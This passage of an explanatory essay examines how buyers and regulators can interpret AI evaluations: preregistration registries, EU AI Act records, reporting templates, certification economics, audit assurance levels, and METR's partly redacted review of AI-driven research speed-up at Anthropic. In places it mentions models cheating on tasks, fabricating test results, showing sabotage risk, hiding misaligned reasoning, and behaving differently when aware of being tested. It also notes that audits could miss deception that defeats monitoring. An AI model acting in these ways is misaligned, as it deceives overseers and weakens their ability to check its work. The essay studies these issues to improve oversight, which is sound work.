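| Sealed | The tasks, and all names until launch | The tasks |

The lab announces, accurately, that independent testers found serious flaws in only 1.8% of tasks. Without the registry, the software firm choosing a coding system would have only that figure. The registry lets the firm combine the results for all three versions, which show 30 flaws in 1,200 tasks, or 2.5%.

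The differences between the versions are small enough to be due to chance. If each had a true flaw rate of 2.5%, each would pass a full test about 30% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three would pass is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In that case, B's pass would be weak evidence that B meets the 2% limit. It's also possible that the lab trained B more carefully and that B is safer, but the entry doesn't contain enough information to tell.

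The firm asks the evaluator to register a new test of B alone on 500 new tasks, and B leaves 13 flaws, a rate of 2.6%. The firm should rely mainly on this figure, because B was the only version tested and nobody chose it for its score on those tasks. That rate may still be acceptable if a person reviews the code, but the firm would now be planning for about 40% more flaws than advertised.

### What existing records include and omit

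The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, which is probably the nearest thing to an official AI registry. It covers systems for uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, so a general-purpose model like Sol doesn't need an entry just because it is on sale. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires companies to register a high-risk system before they put it on the market, and public bodies to register their use of one. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the authorities can read.

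Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a public entry identifies the company and the system, describes the system's purpose and basic logic, and shows whether the system is on the market or the company has recalled it. It also includes the instructions for use, a declaration that the system meets the law's requirements and, where there is one, a certificate from an outside body. The entry has no field for test results or failed attempts to get a certificate. A company that decides its system is not high-risk must still register it and name the legal exception that applies, but a 2026 amendment removed the field for summarising its reasons.

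*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has moved the main deadline for such systems to December 2, 2027, so buyers may find few declarations and certificates until then.

The AI Act comes closer to preregistration when a company wants to test a high-risk system in real conditions before selling it. The company must usually register the test under a unique identification number, according to *Article 60*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. RGPD's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the required details, which include a summary of the test plan. But under Article 71, only the authorities can see these entries unless the company agrees to make them public, so they may help a regulator notice an abandoned test but usually won't help a buyer.

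Shared repositories, by contrast, record results. A well-known early example is HELM, a Stanford University project that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). Until then, models had been tested on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, and some prominent models shared no tests. The project ran 30 models on almost all of the tests under the same conditions, and published the prompts and the models' answers. Because the project's staff chose the tests, labs couldn't leave out the ones their models failed. But such a repository covers only models its operators can access, and it doesn't show whether a lab had already trained its model on the same public questions.

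*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, based on how security researchers report software faults. The person reporting a flaw would state which system and version has it, how to reproduce it, whom it could affect, and how severe and common it seems. The paper also proposes a shared way to pass reports on to other companies, since the same flaw often affects several models.

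Such reports would reveal the results that labs have the most reason to omit, but not the tests that found nothing. Suppose 1,000 people probe one model and report ten flaws, while 50 people probe another and report two. The first model has five times as many reports, but people found flaws in it at a quarter of the rate. A buyer who compared only the number of reports would wrongly choose the second model.

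| Record | What it contains | What a buyer can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | Systems, their purpose and status, certificates and declarations | Test results, failed attempts at certification |
| HELM | Results of the same tests on many models, with prompts and answers | Labs' private runs, results for models the operators can't reach |
| Standard flaw reports | Particular failures and how to reproduce them | How many tests found no flaw |
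| Evaluation registry | Plans, versions, results, withdrawals and missing results | Tests that nobody registered |

These records would be more useful together. An entry in the evaluation registry and a later flaw report could cite the fingerprint of the same model version. The software firm could then see both how that version did in planned tests and what went wrong after launch.

### Models that change every few weeks

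One objection to preregistering AI evaluations is that it takes too long. Drug trials often last for years, so a few days spent registering one make little difference. An outside AI evaluator may have the final model for only a few days before launch, and the lab may replace that model within months. On this view, preregistration would either delay every launch or produce careful records of models that are no longer in use.

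Evaluators can avoid the delay by registering a method once. For each new model version, they would add only its fingerprint, the date and the planned number of runs, which should take minutes. Some scientific journals also review a study's plan before the work begins, a format called Registered Reports that more than 300 journals had adopted by late 2021. Such a review would be too slow for a test in launch week, but it could work well for the registered method.

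Rapid change also gives labs more versions to choose from. Meta had 27 variants of its models on one ranking within about a month. Buyers have a greater need to know how many times a lab tried when it can try more often, so rapid change is partly a reason to have a registry.

The objection is stronger against rigid plans. New models do things nobody planned for, so an evaluator who reported only the planned measure might leave out the most important finding. METR would have done this if it had reported only Sol's time horizon. A registry should let evaluators publish unplanned findings if they label them as unplanned. A lab has good reason to search its results for something reassuring, so a reassuring unplanned finding deserves more suspicion from buyers than a worrying one.

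A registry can't keep an old result up to date, but if the lab alters the model after the test, the fingerprint will no longer match and the buyer will know the published score belongs to a different version.

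## How much detail a report or certificate should give

A registry can show a buyer that a test took place, but the buyer still has to interpret the result. An evaluator can publish a full account of the test or just a grade, such as "pass". Buyers with the time and skill to read a full account can judge for themselves how easily a bad system could have earned the same result. A grade is quicker to read, but it leaves that judgement to the evaluator.

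### Six things to know about a test

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 papers on AI evaluation and proposes a template for describing the circumstances of a test. The template covers six main features, and a buyer who doesn't know about one of them can easily draw a wrong conclusion. The paper also scores 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by labs and outside evaluators. The last column of this table shows how many reports scored zero on each feature.

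| Feature | What readers learn | Wrong conclusion it helps prevent | Reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | "They found no security flaws, so there are none," when nobody on the team knew how to look | 8 of 20 |
| Scope | The version, tools and uses tested | "This result covers the system I'm buying" | 0 |
| Methodology | How the test worked and how to interpret the score | "A high score means it will do my work well" | 0 |
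| Resource access | What the evaluators could see, and their time and computing power | "They would have found any serious problem" | 13 |
| Process integrity | Who chose and paid the evaluators, and on what terms | "The lab picked them for their skill," when it picked them for their leniency | 17 |
| Review mechanisms | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | "Someone would have caught a mistake" | 2 |

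These counts make the reports look more complete than they were. Every report described its scope, but none explained what changes would make its findings out of date. Only two reports scored zero on review, but that category also covers summaries and definitions. Only six described any review of the work. The three that mentioned integrity mostly described contracts with people hired to provide human scores for comparison, rather than with the evaluators. No report got full marks for access or integrity.

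The scores measure openness, so a report can get full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why. Some evaluators have also become more open since then. For instance, METR's 2026 report on Sol described METR's access and OpenAI's right to approve the text.

Access matters because the same sentence can describe very different amounts of work. Suppose a system has a flaw that appears once in 500 tasks. An evaluator with time for 100 tasks would miss it 82% of the time, while one with time for 2,000 would miss it 2% of the time. Both could truthfully write "we found no serious flaws". A buyer who was 50% confident beforehand that the system didn't have this flaw should be 55% confident after the short test and 98% confident after the long one.

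### Why access is not enough

Labs have started to offer outsiders more access. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16, 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access its chief executive Sam Altman had promised. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the American think tank Brookings, discusses how to ensure that the results of such arrangements are useful.

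Suppose a lab announces that an evaluator had complete access for three months. Buyers learn that the evaluator could have found a fault, but they don't know whether it looked for one, what it found or whether it was free to publish.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks embedded evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. It also asks labs to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff. If two of three evaluators found the risk low and the third did not, a joint conclusion of "low" would leave readers unaware of the disagreement.

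### How to report a score

Staufer and colleagues leave most details of method to more specialised guides. One such guide, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers question-based tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. For example, labs should state how many questions the test had, which version of the model took it, and how human experts scored on it. They should also state which scores would show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test.

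*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria tallied, all three reports failed to meet the same seven. For example, none gave a sample question or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

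One example from Reed and colleagues shows how missing details can mislead a reader. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the humans had answered a harder version of one test.

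OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. It had used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which hadn't been published when OpenAI wrote its report, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference. OpenAI did explain a similar change to another test.

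*What information should AI evaluators share?* is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance for the AAIMES Network, an international network of government testing bodies. It covers all kinds of evaluation in less detail, and recommends that almost every evaluation include a confidence interval. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If both models had the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the four-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance.

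The three guides overlap, but they differ on two points that matter to buyers:

| | Staufer and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | AAIMES Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's conflicts of interest | Detailed questions about pay, contracts and past relationships | No question in the checklist | Evaluators should disclose them |
| Details too sensitive to publish | Redact them | Show them to an independent body, which vouches for them in the report | Describe how the test was made, and share more with trusted bodies and the developer |

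STREAM's way of handling sensitive details is the most useful to the public, because readers learn that somebody independent has seen what is missing. But a lab could meet all of STREAM's criteria while hiding that most of its evaluator's income came from the lab, so a buyer would also need the integrity questions from *Audit Cards*. Neither guide can guarantee that the answers are true, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe, because a badly designed test can still be well reported.

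### Why a certifier might reveal only a pass

Profit may explain why many certifiers publish so little detail, even though it is useful. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors may make the most money by revealing only that a product meets a minimum standard.

A small example shows why. Three labs have systems worth $90, $60 and $30 per user to any buyer, and a fourth has a system that would leave the buyer worse off by $40 per user. Buyers pay what they expect a system to be worth, or nothing if they expect it to leave them worse off. The only certifier can measure every system at no cost and charges the same fee per user to any lab that wants a certificate.

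| What the certifier publishes | Most profitable fee | Systems whose labs pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | $60 | $90 and $60 | $120 |
| Only whether the system is worth more than nothing | $60 | $90, $60 and $30 | $180 |

If the certifier publishes exact values, the lab with the $30 system won't pay $60 for a certificate. The certifier could attract that lab by cutting the fee to $30, but would then earn only $90 in total. If the certifier publishes only a pass, buyers will pay $60 for any certified system, because that is the average value of the three passing systems. They will pay nothing for an uncertified system, because they assume it is the harmful one. All three passing labs are therefore willing to pay up to $60 for a certificate, so the certifier can collect $180, the full value of their systems.

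Buyers pay a fair price on average, but they can't tell the $90 system from the $30 one. The certificate also gives the lab with the $30 system little reason to improve it, since that lab already gets the same pass as the best lab. Albano and Lizzeri (1997) found in *A monopolistic market for certification* that how much a certifier reveals strongly affects the quality producers choose.

Now suppose a rival certifier offers to publish exact values for $20. The lab with the $90 system would switch, because it would keep $70 instead of nothing. The systems left with only a pass would then be worth $45 on average, so the lab with the $60 system would have a reason to switch too, unless the first certifier charged almost nothing. Lizzeri showed that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way.

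The example assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly and reports it honestly, that labs can't prove quality any other way, that quality is already fixed, and that buyers distrust systems without a certificate. Several of these assumptions fit AI poorly. Labs can publish their own results, tests are imperfect, and some evaluators, such as METR, are nonprofits with reasons to publish other than profit. The result is more relevant to a future market in which companies sell safety labels to labs.

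Even without a monopoly, sellers may prefer simple labels. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) concluded in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. The law can require more detail, as it does for some household appliances in America. According to the economics paper *Coarse Grades*, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory on large appliances, gives its energy use and expected energy cost. A seller with a mediocre appliance can't opt out of the compulsory label.

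Still, a simple label may lead more sellers to seek certification. In the example above, the lab with the $30 system gets a certificate only if the certifier keeps the exact value secret. If buyers would otherwise know nothing about that system, a pass is more useful to them than no certificate.

### Grading the depth of the check

A grade can also describe how thoroughly someone checked a claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four *assurance levels* for audits of leading labs. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

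| Level | Typical work | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system, with some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
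| 2: moderate | Months of examining systems and company practices, with internal records and staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside those areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
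| 4: very high | Continuous checks that extend to the hardware, by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the highest that evaluators had reached. They recommended it as a starting point for all leading labs and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They described the cost estimates as very uncertain.

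The wording of a conclusion should reflect the level of the audit. A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor might report that they repeated the lab's own tests and confirmed that the lab followed its release procedure. An insurer could learn much more from the level 2 conclusion about whether to trust what the lab says about itself.

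A high assurance level doesn't mean that a system is safe. Auditors could spend years inside a lab and conclude, with high assurance, that its safeguards are very poor. Buyers therefore need both the level and the finding. Suppose all good systems pass, a level 1 audit catches 40% of bad systems, and a level 3 audit catches 95%. For a buyer who starts 50% confident that a system is good, the four possible results mean very different things:

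| | Auditors find the system acceptable | Auditors find it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 62.5% confident that it is good | Certain that it is bad |
| Level 3 | 95% confident that it is good | Certain that it is bad |

Auditors sometimes wrongly fail good systems too, particularly in hurried work, so a bad result at level 1 would leave some doubt. But a buyer who saw only "level 1" on one system and "level 3" on another might choose the second even if its auditors had failed it. Advertising makes this mistake more likely, since a lab can truthfully advertise "a level 3 audit" without mentioning the result.

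A level can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This would fill the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in all 20 reports.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. To get a certificate, a company must have policies for AI, assign responsibility for them, assess the risks and effects of its systems, check its own performance and correct problems. An outside certification body examines the company's records and interviews its staff. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check at least once a year.

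The certificate is therefore evidence about company practice. It doesn't show that any particular model is safe or accurate, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and the certification body doesn't have to test the model's capabilities. One lab might decide to tolerate serious security flaws in 1% of coding tasks, and another in 5%. Both could get a certificate if they made, recorded and followed those decisions in the way the standard requires.

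A buyer should also read the certificate's scope, since it may cover only some of a company's products or offices. A certificate would give the software firm considering Sol reason to expect that OpenAI has someone responsible for handling a complaint about fabricated test results, but the firm would learn almost nothing from it about how often Sol fabricates them.

### What evaluators need to keep secret

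Publishing everything about a test can ruin it, because labs may train later models on the questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones.

Keeping questions off the internet may not be enough to keep them secret. Evaluators usually test a commercial model by sending questions to the lab's computers, where the lab could record them. An evaluator who wants to repeat the test needs either the lab's agreement not to keep the questions or a supply of new ones.

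Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content, such as its questions and answers, private and publishing its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, roughly follows this approach. Its owner keeps the questions in use secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US government similarly keeps the images in its face recognition test secret but publishes detailed results, including differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

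AI tests vary more:

| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness for a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | Almost all public | Public | Models may have trained on the questions |
| SEAL, from the company Scale AI | Private | Partly public | Outsiders can't repeat the tests, and Scale AI also supplies training data to labs |
| Chatbot Arena | New questions from users | Mostly public | Labs can tailor models to the known scoring system |

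Keeping test questions private protects buyers from labs that train on the test, but it also means buyers must trust the evaluator more. For example, if the training data Scale AI sells resembles its secret tests, its customers' models may score well without being better at other work, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

Truong and colleagues would also keep scoring thresholds private, which seems a mistake for safety reports. Without the threshold, a buyer can't tell whether a test was hard to pass. The scoring rule matters just as much, as METR's three estimates for Sol showed. Publishing the rule for counting cheating wouldn't reveal any test answers. Some labs might tailor their models to a known rule, but if the rule counts cheating as failure, doing so would be an improvement.

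Evaluators can check for memorised answers by using both public and secret questions. Suppose a model scores 72% on 500 public questions and 60% on 500 equally difficult secret ones. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance, so the buyer should suspect that the model has seen some of the public questions and rely on the 60%. The Canadian guidance recommends holding back questions for this kind of comparison. It also warns that labs can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators may need to keep a large share secret.

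Secrecy still makes results harder for readers to interpret. Reed and colleagues point to a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complex task, which have very different implications for risk. A single sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have helped without revealing the other 32.

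Writing a detailed report also takes time that evaluators could spend on testing, and many people won't read it. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level because they lack time and technical knowledge. A short summary accompanied by the full report can serve both these readers and those who want more detail, as long as the summary includes the details most likely to change a reader's decision.

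### One finding in three forms

Suppose an evaluator gives a coding system 400 secret tasks and finds a serious security flaw in 12 of them. The software firm expects to use the system for 1,000 tasks a year, half of which involve logins and passwords. It might see the finding in any of these forms:

| Form | What the evaluator publishes | What the firm can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | "Secure coding: pass. Assurance level 1." | The system met some standard in a fairly brief check. The firm can't estimate how many flaws to expect. |
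| Summary | "The system left a serious flaw in 3% of 400 tasks (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). The limit was 5%. We tested it for three weeks." | The firm should expect about 30 flaws a year. The true rate could be slightly above the limit. |
| Full report | The summary, plus results by type of task, the model version and tools, the scoring rule, a sample task, and the evaluator's expertise, access, payment and reviewers. Ten of the 12 flaws were in the 80 tasks that involved logins. | The flaw rate was 12.5% for login tasks and 0.6% for the rest. The firm should expect about 66 flaws a year, nearly all in login code. |

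With only the grade, the firm might let the system work unsupervised. With the summary, it might check a random sample of the code and miss most of the flaws. With the full report, it can have a person write or review all the login code and let the system do most of the rest. The rate for login tasks is uncertain because it comes from only 80 tasks, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 7%, is more than twice the average in the summary.

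The full report could also help the lab make a sale. A company that never needs login code would expect about six flaws in 1,000 tasks, and might buy a system that it would have rejected if it had expected 30.

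## Conclusions that rest on evidence the reader cannot see

A lab may show an evaluator confidential information on condition that some of it stays private, which can prevent the evaluator from publishing a full report even if it wants to. A conclusion that depends on facts the report doesn't state rests on *undisclosed evidence*. Buck Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an accusation and expects to pick another term because this one sounds so negative.

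A conclusion based on undisclosed evidence requires more trust than a stated fact that readers can't check. If an evaluator writes that a system left a serious security flaw in 12 of 400 secret tasks, readers must trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but they can decide for themselves whether 3% is acceptable. If the evaluator writes only that "based on private facts, things look ok" (Shlegeris's example), readers must also trust its judgement about which facts mattered and what they meant.

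A report is weaker evidence when the reader cannot see what it rests on and has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a lab's research has passed a certain speed, and thinks the chance is 50%. An evaluator with good judgement would say yes 90% of the time if the research had passed that speed and 20% of the time if it had not. An evaluator with poor judgement would say yes half the time in either case. If the insurer knows that the evaluator has good judgement, a yes raises its confidence to 82%. If it thinks good and poor judgement are equally likely, a yes raises its confidence only to 67%. If the insurer could see the evidence, it could start to work out how good the evaluator's judgement is.

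The secrets can belong to the evaluator or the lab. Shlegeris classifies METR's and AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities as protecting the evaluator's secrets, presumably because the test questions have to stay confidential. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports protect the lab's secrets.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

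METR apparently didn't use Anthropic's unreleased models. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team lacked "unrestricted access" to them, which could mean that it had some access. Brinsa is more specific, saying that METR worked from records and interviews and neither asked to try the models nor got the chance. It therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for those models.

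Most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about double the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The result varies a good deal with the method:

| Basis for the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
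|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Adding models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

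METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025.

Readers can check some of these conclusions much better than others. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the scores of unreleased models makes that argument hard to maintain. Readers have to take those scores on trust, but they can see them on a chart and fit a different trend line to them.

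METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic had METR remove the analysis behind this finding before publication. A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow progress may be unable to find out how METR dealt with that possibility. The finding matters more to a regulator than the past growth of a benchmark score does.

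### What METR could say about the gaps

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. In a *redaction summary* at the top of the assessment, METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

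METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Brinsa quotes METR's acknowledgement that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

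A redaction summary is useful even when little or nothing was redacted. Jurkovic and colleagues stated in October that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their review, and that its feedback had led only to minor wording changes, clarifications and better methodology. Without such a statement, readers would have to guess whether the lab had cut material from a short review.

Readers can also infer a little about the hidden evidence from the November summary. METR's overall estimate is close to its main benchmark result and well above the 1.4 it got by including other developers, so the hidden evidence probably didn't strongly support a lower figure. Mowshowitz goes further and thinks METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent analyst might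 have read it differently. Readers have most to gain from seeing evidence themselves when it is ambiguous in this way.

Readers also can't easily correct for the lab's interests. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the assessment took place while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress could attract investors and alarm regulators, so an outsider who suspected Anthropic of choosing redactions to suit itself wouldn't know whether to adjust METR's estimate up or down.

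Besides redacted evidence, readers also can't see evidence that the evaluator never had. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Bot Mutiny notes that METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the assessment can't support any claim about how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety. Without that disclosure, they might have assumed that METR had done the check and found nothing wrong.

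### A year of agreement and criticism

Readers who have to trust an evaluator's judgement can look at its past judgements. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide a short record.

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without redactions, and asked for further evidence, which it got in writing and in conversation. It said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. It agreed that the risk was low, but was slightly less confident because it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious.

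METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that readers could weigh for themselves.

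In its May 2026 review of the argument about automated research, METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR found problems with the staff survey and also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. Six months later, METR published its own estimate of that speedup.

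In May, METR relied on private material as well as Anthropic's published text. Its updated review lists this material, including an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and a version of a report with five passages missing from the public version. Readers can't tell from such a list what the material showed, but a regulator could use it to request particular documents.

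| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed that it was low | Some claims may be overconfident |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed | Several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Agreed, because of other evidence | Anthropic's evidence is inadequate |
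| November 2026 | Risk from automated research was low in mid-July | Agreed | Anthropic may already have crossed its early warning threshold |

Some arithmetic shows why the fourth column is a reason to take METR's agreement more seriously. A reader who saw only the third column might suspect that METR always agrees.

Imagine a reviewer who is equally likely to be lenient or strict. A lenient reviewer agrees with every claim a lab makes. A strict one agrees with every sound claim but with only 20% of the unsound ones. If half of all claims are sound, the reviewer's record changes what its next agreement is worth:

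| Reviewer's record so far | Chance that it is lenient | Confidence in the next claim if it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 50% | 63% |
| Five agreements and no disagreements | 93% | 51% |
| At least one disagreement | 0% | 83% |

After a reviewer has agreed five times in a row, a sixth agreement is almost worthless as evidence, because the reader has come to suspect that the reviewer would have agreed anyway. A single recorded disagreement rules out a reviewer who agrees with everything. In March and May, METR helped preserve its disagreements by publishing two reviews each time, one of the report as first received and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. It advised readers to use the first. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's corrections might have hidden METR's objections.

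Disagreement shows that a reviewer is strict only if the lab would have preferred to avoid it. A lenient reviewer could add a few harmless criticisms to look strict, and labs might even welcome them. METR's criticisms were more serious. It called evidence inadequate, corrected a miscounted survey answer and disputed whether Anthropic was below its own threshold. But it didn't reject a conclusion that risk was low in any of these four reviews. The risk may have been low every time, in which case a strict reviewer would have agreed too. Readers have good evidence that METR will criticise an argument, but less evidence about what it would do if it thought a model was dangerous and the lab didn't.

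### The case for making evidence public

Six weeks before the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, expressing personal views, wrote that labs' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. In Cotra's view, certifying such a claim therefore doesn't establish much. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, who form hypotheses about risk, look for evidence and publish it so that others can reach their own conclusions.

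Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but would rely on their judgement as little as possible. Cotra expects three benefits. Labs could learn how their rivals handle practical problems such as monitoring, in enough detail to copy what works. They now learn this mostly from public documents, because sharing such details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the labs could also help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have less to gain than labs' employees from moving fast. Finally, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a lab to get away with choosing a friendly one.

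Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as someone who worked on it.

The November assessment partly met this standard. Cotra could conclude from the public text alone that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Another reader could argue from the same text that it hadn't. The threshold is a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, but METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it said might have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 20% faster than in that period, a doubling since then would be only 1.67 times the fastest earlier pace (2 ÷ 1.2). Outsiders can argue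 productively about this because METR published its estimate and the dates it used, but they can't do the same for bottlenecks.

Evidence that could mislead readers who lack context can still be worth publishing with that context. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR published this figure and explained why it treated it as very loose evidence. Brinsa explains that a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for a training run. A newspaper that had only the poll might have reported that Anthropic was progressing 12 times faster, but METR's readers had the reasons for caution and were better informed than if it had left the poll out.

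### Anthropic's reasons for secrecy

Anthropic generally cites misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for redacting information, and lists details of computing power and training as examples of sensitive information. It gave a third reason for the redactions in the November assessment, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

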